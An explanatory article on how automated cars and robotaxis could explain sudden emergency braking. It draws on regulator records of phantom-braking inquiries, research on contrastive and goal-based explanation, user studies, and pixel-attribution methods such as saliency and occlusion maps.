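# How automated cars should explain sudden decisions such as emergency braking

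## What happens when an automated car brakes hard, and who asks why?

An automated car is a road vehicle in which software controls the speed, and usually the steering, for part or all of a trip. Some are private cars whose owner must keep watching the road. Others are robotaxis, which carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. Both kinds can perform emergency braking, which is hard braking that the system starts by itself to avoid a collision or make it less severe. It lasts a second or two and often comes without warning, so the people on board may first learn of any danger when they feel the seat belt pull. A good explanation depends on what made the car brake and on what the person asking can do about it.

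In an invented example, an automated car is travelling at 50 km/h along a street of parked vehicles when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 18 metres ahead. Without braking, the car would reach the pedestrian in about 1.3 seconds, so it brakes hard. A passenger who was reading a message may look up after the pedestrian has stepped back behind the van and see no reason for the braking.

### From sensor to brake

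*The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026), which the news site CleanTechnica reprinted, divides the driving software of Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, into five functions: localization, perception, prediction, planning and control. Other companies divide their software a little differently, but the sequence is a fair guide to what happens in those 1.3 seconds.

The process begins with the car's sensors. Cameras record shapes and colours. Lidar, a laser scanner, builds a live three-dimensional picture of the surroundings, and radar measures an object's distance and speed, according to a Zoox (2025) guide for emergency responders. The van blocks the cameras and lidar much as it would block a driver's view, so they can detect little of the pedestrian until the pedestrian clears the van's edge. Meanwhile, the car works out its own position on the road, which is called localization.

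Perception is the part of the system that turns sensor data into a list of objects with their types, positions and speeds. In the scene, it adds a pedestrian 18 metres ahead who is walking into the car's lane. Each entry is a perceptual judgement about what an object is, where it is and how it is moving. Each part of that judgement can be wrong independently. The software may list a plastic bag as a person, place a real person a metre too far to the left, or register someone standing still as walking.

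Prediction then estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. The pedestrian might keep crossing, freeze, or jump back. The planner, which sets the car's path and speed, uses all of this to choose between steering round the pedestrian and braking, and to decide how hard to brake. The choice also depends on the car's own speed and direction, the movements of other road users, and the grip of the road surface, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*. Control carries out the plan. The driving software sends an electronic command, with no need to move a pedal, the braking system sets the force, and the anti-lock and stability systems keep the tyres from skidding.

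A mistake at any of these points can cause the same sudden braking. A passenger can't tell from the jolt whether the car misjudged where a pedestrian was or where she was heading.

Some designs do not separate the stages. Waymo (2026), the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, describes "pure end-to-end" systems, in which a neural network turns raw pixels directly into steering commands, and warns that it is hard to understand how such a system reaches its decisions. Waymo has an interest in giving this warning because it is defending its own architecture, but the practical difficulty is real. If the software keeps no list of objects, an engineer cannot look up whether it labeled something a pedestrian unless the designers add an output that supplies the label.

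### The backup brake

Many automated cars have a separate backup that can overrule the planner. In Zoox's vehicles, a collision checker uses its own perception and algorithms to examine the path that the main software has planned, and it can intervene if it finds the path unsafe. The Next Web (2026) describes this power as a veto and the arrangement as unusual. Zoox gave more detail in a job notice, *Senior/Staff Software Engineer*, for the team that builds what it calls the Collision Avoidance System. That system runs in parallel with the main one and processes raw sensor data with a mix of deep learning and geometric algorithms to detect near-collisions with obstacles along the intended path. Waymo has a comparable AI-based safety system, separate from its driving software, that monitors every trajectory the software proposes.

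The car in the pedestrian example could have stopped in two ways. In one version, the main perception system detects her at once and the planner orders the stop. In another, main perception misses her for a few tenths of a second, the planner maintains the car's speed, and the backup system stops the car because something solid is in the way. The backup's geometric check may establish that the path is blocked without identifying the obstacle. The pedestrian is there in both versions and the passenger feels the same stop, but "the car braked because it recognised a pedestrian" is true in the first version and may well be false in the second.

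Automated cars can also stop suddenly when no other road user is involved. Zoox's test vehicles have "nogo" events, which BGR describes as a total shutdown of the autonomous systems in response to an internal issue, and these can stop the car very suddenly. Sometimes the sensors cannot make out what is ahead. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, records that on 20 June 2026 an empty Zoox robotaxi encountered heavy smoke that obscured a fire scene. The vehicle drove in, then braked hard while trying to steer away.

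### Who is asking

How a person can use an explanation depends on their role in the car, which varies with the degree of automation. Driver assistance helps someone who is driving. It includes adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a gap to the car in front, and automatic emergency braking, which is now common in ordinary cars and acts only when a crash looks close. Supervised automation steers, accelerates and brakes continuously while a driver watches and stands ready to take over. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is the best-known example. Tesla classes it as Level 2 on the scale of SAE International, the engineering body whose definitions the industry uses. The US crash investigator NTSB notes that the driver remains fully responsible for driving at this level. The industry also calls Level 2 driver assistance, which is confusing because watching a machine drive is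 a different task from driving. In a driverless service such as Waymo's, nobody on board has to supervise the driving.

Just after a hard stop, the supervising driver has to choose between leaving the system alone and overriding it with a pedal, and the right choice depends on why the car braked. If a pedestrian is in the lane, pressing the accelerator could be fatal. On a fast road with nothing ahead and traffic closing from behind, it may be the safest thing to do. The driver will not read a message in 1.3 seconds, but an explanation can help him just after the stop and when he decides how closely to watch the next time.

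A robotaxi passenger has no pedals, but she can ask for the ride to stop. She can also understand what happened, which may calm or alarm her. An explanation detailed enough to help an engineer would be mostly useless to her.

The engineer needs to know which step failed in order to repair the software. Two crashes in April 2024 show why a passenger's explanation may not be enough for this. Both involved Zoox test vehicles with a safety driver on board, and in both a motorcycle ran into the back of a car that had braked unnecessarily hard. The chronology that Zoox filed with NHTSA gives different causes. In Las Vegas, on 24 April, the software overreacted to a cyclist alongside the car. In San Francisco four days later, it wrongly predicted a collision when a motorcyclist weaving through traffic came up fast from behind and crossed from the left to the right of the lane. Zoox put interim restrictions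 in place within a day of each crash, released new software to its test fleet in July and to its driverless vehicles in November, and told the regulator that neither problem had recurred. "There was a cyclist beside us" would have been a true answer for a passenger in Las Vegas, but the engineer would still have needed to know why the software braked so hard for a cyclist beside the car.

Regulators ask as well. In *Information Request ID PE24015-1*, a letter to Zoox, NHTSA asked for information about the software's behaviour and its braking. One of the agency's concerns was for road users behind the car, who never get an explanation. Carscoops quoted its view that the risk was "particularly acute" for them, since they cannot reasonably anticipate a sudden stop. In its closing document, *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), NHTSA concluded that Zoox's vehicles had contributed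 to four collisions. All four involved a vulnerable road user, a category that includes pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and three caused injuries. Zoox issued a recall in March 2025, although it had maintained in its talks with the agency that neither problem was a defect.

For all these people, an explanation is an account of what led the system to act as it did, given in answer to "why?". Trust is a person's attitude that the system will do well, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is what the person does, such as leaving the system in control or stepping in. Trust and reliance don't always match. For example, a driver may say that she distrusts her car's cruise control but use it every day because her commute is dull.

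### Braking for nothing

People in an automated car mainly need to ask why it braked hard when they saw no hazard. Sometimes the car has braked for a hazard that is not there, which is called false braking or, by most drivers and journalists, phantom braking. The largest public record of it concerns Tesla.

On 16 February 2022, NHTSA opened an inquiry into unexpected braking in about 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. Owners had filed 314 complaints by then, up from 99 at the end of 2021. *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the document with which NHTSA closed the inquiry, describes a typical event in which a car at highway speed slows by 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) within one to three seconds, and the driver sees no vehicle ahead that could explain it. Many of the complaints involved fast roads in sunshine, with shadows on the surface. Drivers usually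 pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not stop or leave their lane.

The inquiry covered Tesla's cruise control and its Autopilot and Full Self-Driving systems. NHTSA said the problem was "separate and distinct" from automatic emergency braking, which on these cars comes with audible and visual collision warnings. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether Tesla's emergency brake activates without cause. It does show that when a car slows sharply and people can find no reason, they override it, and some write to the government.

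New reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in 2026 up to 29 June, when the case closed. Software updates that Tesla released in February and March 2022 to address the problem may explain much of the fall. But NHTSA also noticed that complaints tended to arrive when the subject was in the news, so the counts partly reflect publicity. They also cover only a small fraction of the incidents. After including Tesla's own records and removing duplicates, the agency counted about 25,900, none of which involved a crash. It closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but added that closure was not a finding that no defect exists. After more than four years, the firmest public answer drivers got about why their cars slowed down was that some of Tesla's data correlated with the company's switch in mid-2021 from combined radar and cameras to cameras alone.

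The loudest complaints about robotaxis have come from the workers who test them. In August 2026 TechCrunch reported on injury data that Waymo's and Zoox's test operations had supplied to the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration for 2024 and 2025. BGR, summarising that report, mentions whiplash and sprains from hard braking and sudden manoeuvres. Transdev, the contractor that employs Waymo's testers, reported 11 injuries for 2025, largely from aggressive braking. One driver in Phoenix could not work for more than 150 days after an unexplained braking event, and in at least two other cases the car braked hard for no clear reason. Zoox's drivers described repeated abrupt stops, some for nonexistent road debris.

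SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* reports at least 24 injuries, while Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* reports "upwards of 20". Both totals include injuries that false braking didn't cause. In one case, a spinning steering wheel bent a driver's hand. Another driver lost 175 days of work after a Waymo braked for children who really were in its path, a stop most people would want the car to make. In response to TechCrunch, Waymo pointed to the tens of millions of miles its cars have driven with human operators. Zoox said that hard braking is sometimes necessary and that the injuries were minimal for the distance covered.

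Zoox has a point about necessity. A developer can cut false braking by making the software wait for stronger evidence, but the car keeps moving while the software waits, and in the scene with the van it has only 18 metres. Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem* reports that when a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, the company defended the car by saying it had braked more quickly than a human driver likely would have. The software also has to cope with other people's bad driving. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* covers 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that were serious enough to injure someone or set off an airbag. Many involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

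It is harder to tell how often paying passengers experience such stops. Zoox test drivers told TechCrunch that their modified Toyota Highlanders were still braking too hard in July 2026, more than a year after the recall. But the workplace-safety data covers only employees, as SlashGear points out, so it does not include a passenger with a sore neck.

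## What makes an answer to "why did it brake?" adequate?

A passenger who asks why the car braked could get many true answers. For example, the brake pads gripped the discs, a pedestrian stepped out, a van had hidden the pedestrian from view, and an engineer had chosen how much collision risk the software should accept before braking at full force. All of these helped cause the stop, but most would not help the passenger understand it. Philosophers and psychologists have long studied why people accept one cause as the explanation and pass over others, and their findings are a reasonable place to start.

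### What people expect from an explanation

Tim Miller's review of the social sciences, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017; journal version 2019), did much to bring this work to engineers. One of its main findings is that explanations are contrastive, meaning that people want to know why one thing happened rather than another. A shorter paper by Miller and colleagues, *Explainable AI* (2017), gives the general form as "Why P rather than Q?", where P is what happened and Q, the foil, is what the person expected instead, which they usually leave unspoken.

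In the street scene, the foil depends on what the person saw. The passenger who was reading a message looked up at an empty road, so she wants to know why the car braked rather than drove on, and "someone stepped out" answers her. A passenger who was watching the road already knows about the pedestrian. He wants to know why the car braked hard rather than gently, and "someone stepped out" gives him nothing new. An engineer might ask why the car braked rather than steered round the pedestrian, and the answer could be a cyclist in the next lane. In *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), Miller traces the point to the philosopher Alan Garfinkel, who argued that different contrasts create different contexts and that an explanation is always relative to one of them.

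Contrast also narrows the list of causes. Germund Hesslow, whose account Miller describes in the same paper, separated the many conditions that contribute to an event from the few that explain it. A second before the stop, the car already had working brakes and a speed of 50 km/h, so neither explains why it braked instead of driving on, but the pedestrian does. Hesslow added that the contrast shows which causes the questioner doesn't know, which is how a good answer fits what she already knows.

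The philosopher Peter Lipton argued that a contrastive question is often easier to answer than a request for the full cause, because the answer need only cover the difference between the two cases. This helps developers, who can establish that the car would have driven on had the lane been clear without tracing the braking decision through every number in a neural network. However, the software has to infer which alternative the person asking has in mind (the foil), and it will sometimes be wrong.

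Dennis Temple argued against the theory soon after early versions of it appeared, and *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports a criticism by David-Hillel Ruben, who doubts that causal explanations are always contrastive and thinks older theories could handle the contrast anyway. This dispute about what explanation is does little to weaken the practical advice, since a passenger who is surprised by a stop was expecting something else.

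Miller's review also found that people rarely expect a complete list of causes. They select one or two, with some bias, and treat those as the explanation. They respond better to causes than to probabilities, so "a pedestrian stepped out" will usually satisfy a listener more than the probability of a collision. They also explain things in conversation, where the listener can object or ask for more.

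Whether a cause is a good one to cite depends on what the listener will do with the answer. An answer that reassures a robotaxi passenger might not help a supervising driver decide what to do.

### Explaining a machine by what it detected and aimed at

These findings don't settle which kind of cause an explanation should cite. The stop had causes in the brake fluid, in the network's arithmetic and in the software's estimate of what was in the lane. The philosopher Daniel Dennett sorted such options into three "stances", or ways of predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance means applying the laws of physics to the thing's materials. The design stance means relying on how its parts are meant to work. In a car, for example, perception passes a list of objects to the planner, which sets the speed. The intentional stance means treating the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and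 goals and working out what it ought to do next.

Dennett's favourite example was a chess computer. Someone who knows the position of the pieces, and assumes that the program wants to win, can rank the legal moves from best to worst and expect it to play one of the top few. This is much faster than working through millions of lines of code. An automated car can be predicted in the same way. Someone who knows that it has detected a pedestrian in its lane, and assumes that its goal is to avoid hitting her, can predict that it will brake.

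Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, builds on Dennett to defend simple explanations of complicated systems. Critics, including the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, object that such explanations are incomplete and do not mirror how the network computes its output. Zerilli replies that people can often judge whether a decision was justified if the explanation describes it in terms of something like beliefs and goals, and matches the system's behaviour closely enough to support predictions clearly better than chance.

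Zerilli's first argument, parity, is that when a machine takes over a person's job, the standards for explaining that person's decisions should carry over unless there is a reason to change them. City councillors who ban tall buildings give two or three considerations, such as a wish to protect a park, and the public judges the ban on those without scanning the councillors' brains. Human brains are at least as hard to read as neural networks, so Zerilli sees no reason to hold networks to a stricter standard.

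The second argument is that the two features help the listener. Beliefs and goals reduce a huge calculation to something a person can hold in mind. Prediction provides a check on them, because if the cited factors really produced the outcome, they should produce it again when events repeat. Zerilli's example is an image classifier that researchers trained to tell wolves from huskies. It relied on snow in the background, since the training pictures of wolves generally had snow in them. Anyone told that "it took the snow as a sign of a wolf" can see that the classification was unjustified, even if they know nothing about the network's internal weights.

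Braking decisions seem well suited to this kind of explanation. A passenger can use her own knowledge of how careful people drive to judge that the stop was right if the explanation is "the car detected a pedestrian entering its lane 18 metres ahead and braked to avoid hitting her", or wrong if it is "the car took a shadow for an obstacle". Zerilli states that such an explanation only makes a decision open to assessment and does not show that it was a good one.

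### When that is not enough

Zerilli names several cases that call for a deeper account, one at the level of design:

- **The simple account predicts badly.** If a car has supposedly braked for shadows but drives calmly through most of them, "it took a shadow for an obstacle" has missed something.
- **The system is very simple.** The less a system's workings resemble a decision, the more fully people can expect someone to describe them. A backup brake that only checks whether solid matter blocks the path might be an example.
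- **The reason is known but nobody can tell what to make of it.** Zerilli cites a medical model that linked asthma with recovery from pneumonia. The likely explanation was that hospitals treat asthmatic patients more aggressively. Without that background, the bare correlation would have been no guide to whether the model's advice was sound.
- **Something has broken, or someone wants to improve it.** Zoox's engineers were in this position after their software overreacted to the cyclist in Las Vegas.

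An older objection is that talk of beliefs and goals misdescribes a machine. Zerilli thinks something in the machine plays the role that a belief plays when we interpret a person. He treats the words as more than metaphor, though he does not claim that networks literally believe things. If treating the machine this way makes its behaviour easier to predict, he thinks no further claim about the nature of belief is necessary. He concedes that the analogy is weaker for goals. A network that scores prisoners for parole has only the trivial goal of producing scores. The analogy suits a car better because its planner keeps correcting its course as the street changes, which makes it more like the chess programs and thermostats to which Zerilli readily ascribes goals.

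His answer deals with the philosophical objection better than with the practical one. Ordinary words for mental states can imply a good deal of other knowledge. A passenger who hears that the car "saw a child" may assume it also knows that children run after balls and follow their friends into the road, which it may not. "Detected a pedestrian" implies less because it attributes only a perceptual judgement to the car, and a braking explanation rarely needs to attribute any belief beyond that.

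An explanation can also predict a system's behaviour correctly but be wrong about its cause. Zerilli discusses a parole model that never receives a prisoner's race but uses criminal history and age, which correlate with it. An explanation that cited race might predict the scores well, and he calls it somewhat misleading but still valuable. Similarly, if the backup brake in the street scene stopped the car because something solid blocked the path, "it recognised a pedestrian" would be false, yet it would correctly predict braking the next time someone stepped out. A supervising driver who believed it would wrongly think the main system had detected the pedestrian. Researchers call an explanation plausible if it sounds right to the listener and faithful if it names what caused the decision, and a driver who will rely on the car again needs a faithful one.

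### How people explain automated cars

People seem to explain what driverless cars do much as they explain what human drivers do. Petrovych, Thellman and Ziemke (2018), in *Human Interpretation of Goal-Directed Autonomous Car Behavior*, gave 49 people in Sweden pictures and short descriptions of eight traffic behaviours, such as giving way at a crossing. In the pictures, 26 participants saw a driver and the other 23 saw an empty driver's seat. Participants rated how intentional each behaviour was on a seven-point scale. They also rated seven possible kinds of cause for it, from a conscious goal to something in the car's surroundings.

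The average rating for intention was 4.32 with a driver and 4.42 without one, and the ratings of causes differed significantly in only three comparisons. With groups this small, failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists. Also, only 17 of the 23 people in the driverless group reported noticing that the car had no driver.

The more useful result for braking is how much the participants agreed with one another. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement in their ratings of intention was 0.96 for cars with a driver and 0.80 for driverless cars. Agreement on whether something in the surroundings had caused the behaviour was 0.64 with a driver and −0.10 without one, which is effectively no agreement. People may readily accept that a driverless car acted on purpose but have no shared idea of what outside the car caused the action, which is what a passenger doesn't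 know after a sudden stop.

Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test of which kinds of explanation people prefer, reported in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*. They made 14 short animations of traffic seen from above. In one, a ball rolls onto the road from behind a truck, the car brakes sharply, and a child emerges. In the first study, 54 people in the United States each watched seven animations and explained the car's behaviour in four ways. They described what it did, explained why it took those actions rather than others to reach its goal (a teleological explanation), explained what had influenced it (mechanistic), and described changes to the scene that would have made it act differently (counterfactual).

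In the second study, 382 other people rated 986 of these explanations, excluding the plain descriptions. Each explanation received five to seven ratings for qualities such as how complete and satisfying it was. People rated mechanisms and purposes slightly higher than counterfactuals, by an estimated 0.10 and 0.09 respectively, which is too close to rank one above the other. Their advantage in helping people judge when to trust the car was smaller, at 0.04 for each, and for purposes the margin of error included zero.

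Purpose did better when raters judged quality. Raters gave an explanation a higher score the more they thought it concerned the car's goals or intentions, and this predicted quality better than any other feature in the analysis. It held even for explanations whose writers had been answering a different question. The link may be partly a halo effect, since the same person gave both ratings and may have seen more purpose in an explanation they already liked. Raters found at least two kinds of explanation in 73% of the texts, and 38% of the plain descriptions contained words of purpose such as "in order to".

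The poor results for counterfactuals don't necessarily count against Miller, although some researchers use "contrastive" and "counterfactual" to mean the same thing. In this experiment, the counterfactual question required people to imagine a different street. The purpose question was why the car did one thing "over different actions", which is close to Miller's "why P rather than Q?". The experiment therefore didn't compare contrast with purpose, and the purpose answers quite possibly did well partly because they included a contrast.

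People wrote explanations of about the same rated quality, and referred to purpose about as much, whether they thought the car was self-driving or ordinary. This fits the Swedish result. However, the writers saw only animations and knew nothing about any car's software, so their explanations are evidence of what sounds right to people, but not of whether such an account would match how a car actually made its decision.

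Omeiza (2022), in *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, tested both which answers people like and what they learn from them. He divided 101 people in the UK into four groups and gave them captioned drawings of an automated car in traffic. One group read what the car was doing, another read why it acted, a third read why it did not do something else, and a fourth read what would happen if it acted in a certain way. Everyone then took a 30-question quiz on traffic scenes without captions.

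| Type of caption | Mean quiz score (of 30) | Mean rating of the explanations (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Why not | 20.2 | 3.34 |
| Why | 17.8 | 3.83 |
| What | 16.1 | 2.83 |
| What if | 15.5 | 3.25 |

The "why not" group learned most, although readers liked plain "why" captions best, so asking passengers which explanation they prefer is a poor way to find out which one helps them understand the car. Some of the "why not" advantage may come from extra information, because those captions also stated the road rule in near misses and collisions. But in scenes with emergency vehicles, both kinds of caption followed the same template, with a circumstance and a justification, and the "why not" group still did significantly better, which is fairly good evidence that the contrast itself helps.

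According to one of Omeiza's "what" captions, the car had stopped to avoid a collision with the green vehicle. Gyevnar and colleagues would class that as a purpose. If the other captions in the group were similar, the group's low score suggests that people learn little from a purpose unless they are also told what the other vehicle did.

### What passengers ask

In all these experiments the researchers chose the questions. In *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (Molaei, Robert and Banovic, 2025), participants asked their own. In the first study, 17 licensed drivers each watched six 30-second videos through a windscreen, two uneventful, two with near-crashes and two with crashes. The footage came from cars with human drivers, and a researcher typed replies to the participants' questions from expert notes on each video. The participants believed that the car was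 driving itself and that they were typing their questions to it.

The participants asked more than 300 questions, which the researchers sorted into five groups:

| What the questions were for | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing trust after something went wrong | 23.9% | "Was anyone hurt?" |
| Learning what the car can do and how it works | 23.3% | "How often can you detect road signs?" |
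| Checking a guess about what happened | 18.5% | "Did the rain affect your braking ability?" |
| Contesting a decision | 18.5% | "Why did you advance when there was a car in front of us?" |
| Learning about the car's situation and condition | 15.5% | "Are your sensors working?" |

Few people asked "why not" or "what if" outright, but many of their questions implied a foil, such as the one about advancing when there was a car in front. They also asked three or four follow-up questions for each main one. One participant asked why the car had moved into the centre lane. The answer, that a vehicle behind was too close, changed the foil, and the participant then asked why the car had not chosen the right lane instead.

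The second study tested whether answers help. Molaei and colleagues randomly assigned 83 new participants to four groups, all of which watched videos of crashes and near-crashes. One group got no explanation, another read a prewritten account of each event, a third could question a chatbot running on GPT-3, and the last had both the account and the chatbot. A quiz then measured how well participants understood what had happened.

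The median score was 56.74 without any explanation, 58.33 with the chatbot alone, and 65.07 with the ready-made text, whether or not the chatbot was added. The chatbot alone was not significantly better than no explanation. People given both may have learned slightly more about automated cars in general, with a median of 68 against 64 on a separate test, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

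The chatbot's answers to questions about the events in the videos were about 95% accurate, but when people had no text to read first, only 42% of their questions were about those events. Someone who missed the pedestrian wouldn't know to ask about her. This is a good reason for a car to offer a short explanation after a hard stop without being asked, and then let the passenger ask for more.

The gain from the text should be discounted somewhat because Molaei and colleagues drew both the text and the quiz from the same expert notes, so the score partly measures whether people remembered what they had just read. Using human drivers also produced some odd reasons. In one example, the chatbot attributed a near miss to its attention being on "communication", which could describe a driver using a phone but makes little sense for a car. The quiz did not test whether an explanation would be true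 of a real automated system.

### Six tests for an answer

Taken together, the theory and the experiments suggest six tests for an explanation of emergency braking:

- **True of the system.** It names something that in fact led the car to brake. People's ratings cannot establish this, so it needs tests of its own on the software.
- **At a level the listener can use.** For passengers and drivers, that usually means what the car detected and what it was trying to avoid. Engineers will often need the design as well.
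- **Contrastive.** It explains the difference between what happened and what the listener expected.
- **Brief.** One or two causes are enough, with more available on request.
- **In time.** It arrives while the listener can still use it. For a supervising driver deciding whether to press the accelerator, that may be a second or two, while a passenger can wait until the car has stopped.
- **Open about doubt.** An answer should admit serious uncertainty in the car's perception, and in view of Miller's finding about probabilities, "probably a pedestrian" is likely to work better than a percentage.

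Five possible answers show how the tests work in the scene with the van. The table assumes that the main perception system detected the pedestrian and the planner ordered the stop. All five answers are brief and could be spoken aloud just after the car stops, so the table covers only the other four tests.

| Answer | True of the system? | Usable by a passenger? | Contrastive? | Open about doubt? |
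|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pixel region 412 was active" | Perhaps | No | No | No |
| "I am braking" | Yes | She knows it already | No | Little to doubt |
| "Someone stepped out" | Yes | Yes | Yes, with driving on | No |
| "Someone stepped out too close for gentle braking" | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a gentler stop | No |
| "Safety is our priority" | Too vague to check | No | No | No |

"Pixel region 412 was active" resembles what a heat map of the camera image conveys. It might give an engineer a lead, but a passenger can't tell from it whether the region showed a person, a shadow or the edge of the van. "I am braking" only describes the action. It could help a driver a little in the first instant, when he may not know whether the car or a fault is slowing him down.

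"Safety is our priority" is a tempting but inadequate answer because it fits every stop the car will ever make, including false braking. It doesn't help the passenger predict the next stop or judge this one, so it also fails Zerilli's standard. People do like explanations that give a purpose. In the experiment by Gyevnar and colleagues, one of the best-rated explanations, at 4.8 out of 5, was that the car acted to obey traffic laws and keep pedestrians safe, but that explanation also mentioned the pedestrians crossing the street.

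"Someone stepped out" is enough for a passenger who looked up too late, but one who saw the pedestrian also needs to hear that gentle braking would not have stopped the car in time. If gentle braking slows a car by 2 metres per second every second, a car at 50 km/h needs about 48 metres to stop and would still be doing about 40 km/h after 18 metres. Stopping within the 18 metres requires a deceleration of at least 5.4 metres per second squared, even if the brakes act instantly. This answer would be honest only if the system could determine that distance was the reason for the hard braking, rather than an overreaction like the one in Las Vegas.

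Both answers begin with "someone", but the system has no grounds for that word if the backup brake stopped the car without identifying the obstacle. In that case, "Something moved into our path, too close for gentle braking" would be true, and the car could add "probably a pedestrian" if its perception had produced a tentative label. Both answers also state as fact what is only the car's judgement of the street. If the detection was doubtful and the road now looks empty, a better answer would be "The car detected something in its path, but it may have been mistaken."

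## What does a map of influential pixels explain, and to whom?

Engineers get explanations roughly like "Pixel region 412 was active" from networks that drive using camera images. These pixel-level explanations show which parts of the sensor image most influenced the output. Engineers usually draw them as heat maps over the image, with the most influential areas in red. Researchers also call them saliency maps or attribution maps.

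In PyC Team's *The tale of the deep learning model that failed my driving exam*, an examiner asks why two candidates stopped at a green light. One, a teenager, says an ambulance was crossing. The other is a neural network, and an AI expert explains that it would have driven on if pixel 2,890 had been a certain shade of green. Both candidates were right to stop, but the examiner cannot tell from the second answer whether the ambulance affected the network's decision.

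### Gradient maps

A colour image reaches the network as a list of numbers, three for each pixel. Suppose the network turns them into a braking score, S, between 0 and 1. If it only multiplied each number by a fixed weight and added the results, the weights would show how much each pixel counted. Real networks are far more complicated, but *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses the fact that a network behaves roughly like such a sum for images very close to the one being examined. The weights in this approximation are the gradient, which measures how fast S changes as each number changes.

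To make the map, the software runs the image through the network, then works backwards through the same calculation to find the gradient for every number. For each pixel it ignores plus and minus signs and keeps the largest of the three colour values:

M(i, j) = max over colours c of |∂S / ∂x(i, j, c)|

Here x(i, j, c) is the value of colour c in row i and column j of the image. A gradient of 0.002 means raising x(i, j, c) by one step would raise the braking score by about 0.002. A single backward pass computes the gradients for the whole image, so the method is fast.

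However, the gradient only describes tiny changes. Once the score is near its maximum, it may barely respond to a small change in the pedestrian's pixels, even if she is the whole reason for the braking. A later method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline image x′, such as a black one, and adds up the gradients on the way to the real image:

IG(i) = (x(i) − x′(i)) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x(i) dα

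In this formula, i stands for one number in the image, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real image. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods, including Grad-CAM, which works on the coarse grids of features inside the network instead of on the pixels. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the score with respect to that grid, adds up the weighted grids, and keeps only the positive values. This produces soft blobs instead of speckles.

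### Hiding part of the image

Occlusion is easier to understand. The engineer covers a region R of the image with a grey patch, runs the network again, and measures how far the score falls:

D(R) = S(image) − S(image with R hidden)

Moving a grey square across an image and recording how the network's score for a label changes gives a map of the regions that influence that score. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) did this in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* with a photograph of a Pomeranian and a ball. When the square covered the dog's face, the score for "pomeranian" dropped sharply and the network's most likely label became "tennis ball".

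In the scene with the parked van, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| What the patch hides | Braking score | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.94 | – |
| The pedestrian | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| The van's edge | 0.70 | 0.24 |

The map would show the pedestrian in deep red and the van's edge in a paler shade. If the car brakes hard whenever the score is above 0.5, hiding the pedestrian would have prevented the stop, but hiding the van's edge would not. Hiding the edge may still lower the score because the network has learned that people step out from behind vans, or because the patch used to hide it also covers part of the pedestrian's arm.

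The drops add up to 0.87, but they are not shares of a total, so nobody can work out from them what would happen if one patch hid both the pedestrian and the van's edge. A grey square is also a strange object to find in the road, and the network may react to it as well as to what it hides. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, warns that tests of this kind are sensitive to the size of the patch and to what replaces the hidden pixels. Filling the gap with a plausible stretch of empty road might give a drop other than 0.63.

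### Attention maps

Some networks calculate weights for different parts of the image as part of their normal work, and engineers can display these at almost no extra cost. The steering network that Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, built reduces each image of 80 by 160 pixels to a grid of 10 by 20 locations. Each of the 200 locations gets a weight:

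α(i) = exp(e(i)) / Σⱼ exp(e(j))

The network computes e(i) from the features at location i and its memory of earlier frames. The formula makes the weights positive and makes them add up to 1. The network multiplies the features at each location by that location's weight before it calculates the steering. The map is an enlarged, blurred picture of the weights.

"Attention" is only a name for this multiplication. A large weight means that the features from a location reached the next stage at nearly full strength, but the next stage may not have used them.

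### The missing word

The map shows where the network was sensitive, but not how it classified what was there. Suppose the developers have to choose whether the car says "I saw a person", "I saw a cardboard figure" or "I saw something I could not name". The occlusion results fit all three. If the network had learned to recognise people, hiding the pedestrian might lower the score to 0.31. The score could fall just as far if the network had classified her as a cardboard figure and also brakes for those, or if it has no categories and reacts to any upright shape in the lane.

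A passenger could easily miss this because the heat map is laid over a photograph. She sees a pedestrian under the red patch and adds the label "pedestrian" herself.

An engineer can get closer to an explanation by making the map for a "pedestrian" score, if the network has one, instead of the braking score. But the word "pedestrian" comes from the label on the output, as "tennis ball" did with the photograph of the dog, and the map adds only the location of the pixels that influenced the score.

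The map also leaves out how far away the pedestrian was and which way she was walking, though both are part of the perceptual judgement and important for braking. The same gap makes false braking harder to diagnose. A red patch on a shadow shows that the shadow influenced the decision, but not what the network treated it as, which could have been a hole in the road or the back of a lorry.

### Heat maps of steering networks

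The best-known early heat maps in driving came from the chip maker NVIDIA. Its PilotNet network, trained on the steering of human drivers, turned images of the road directly into steering commands. Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers*, wanted to find out which parts of the image affected its steering.

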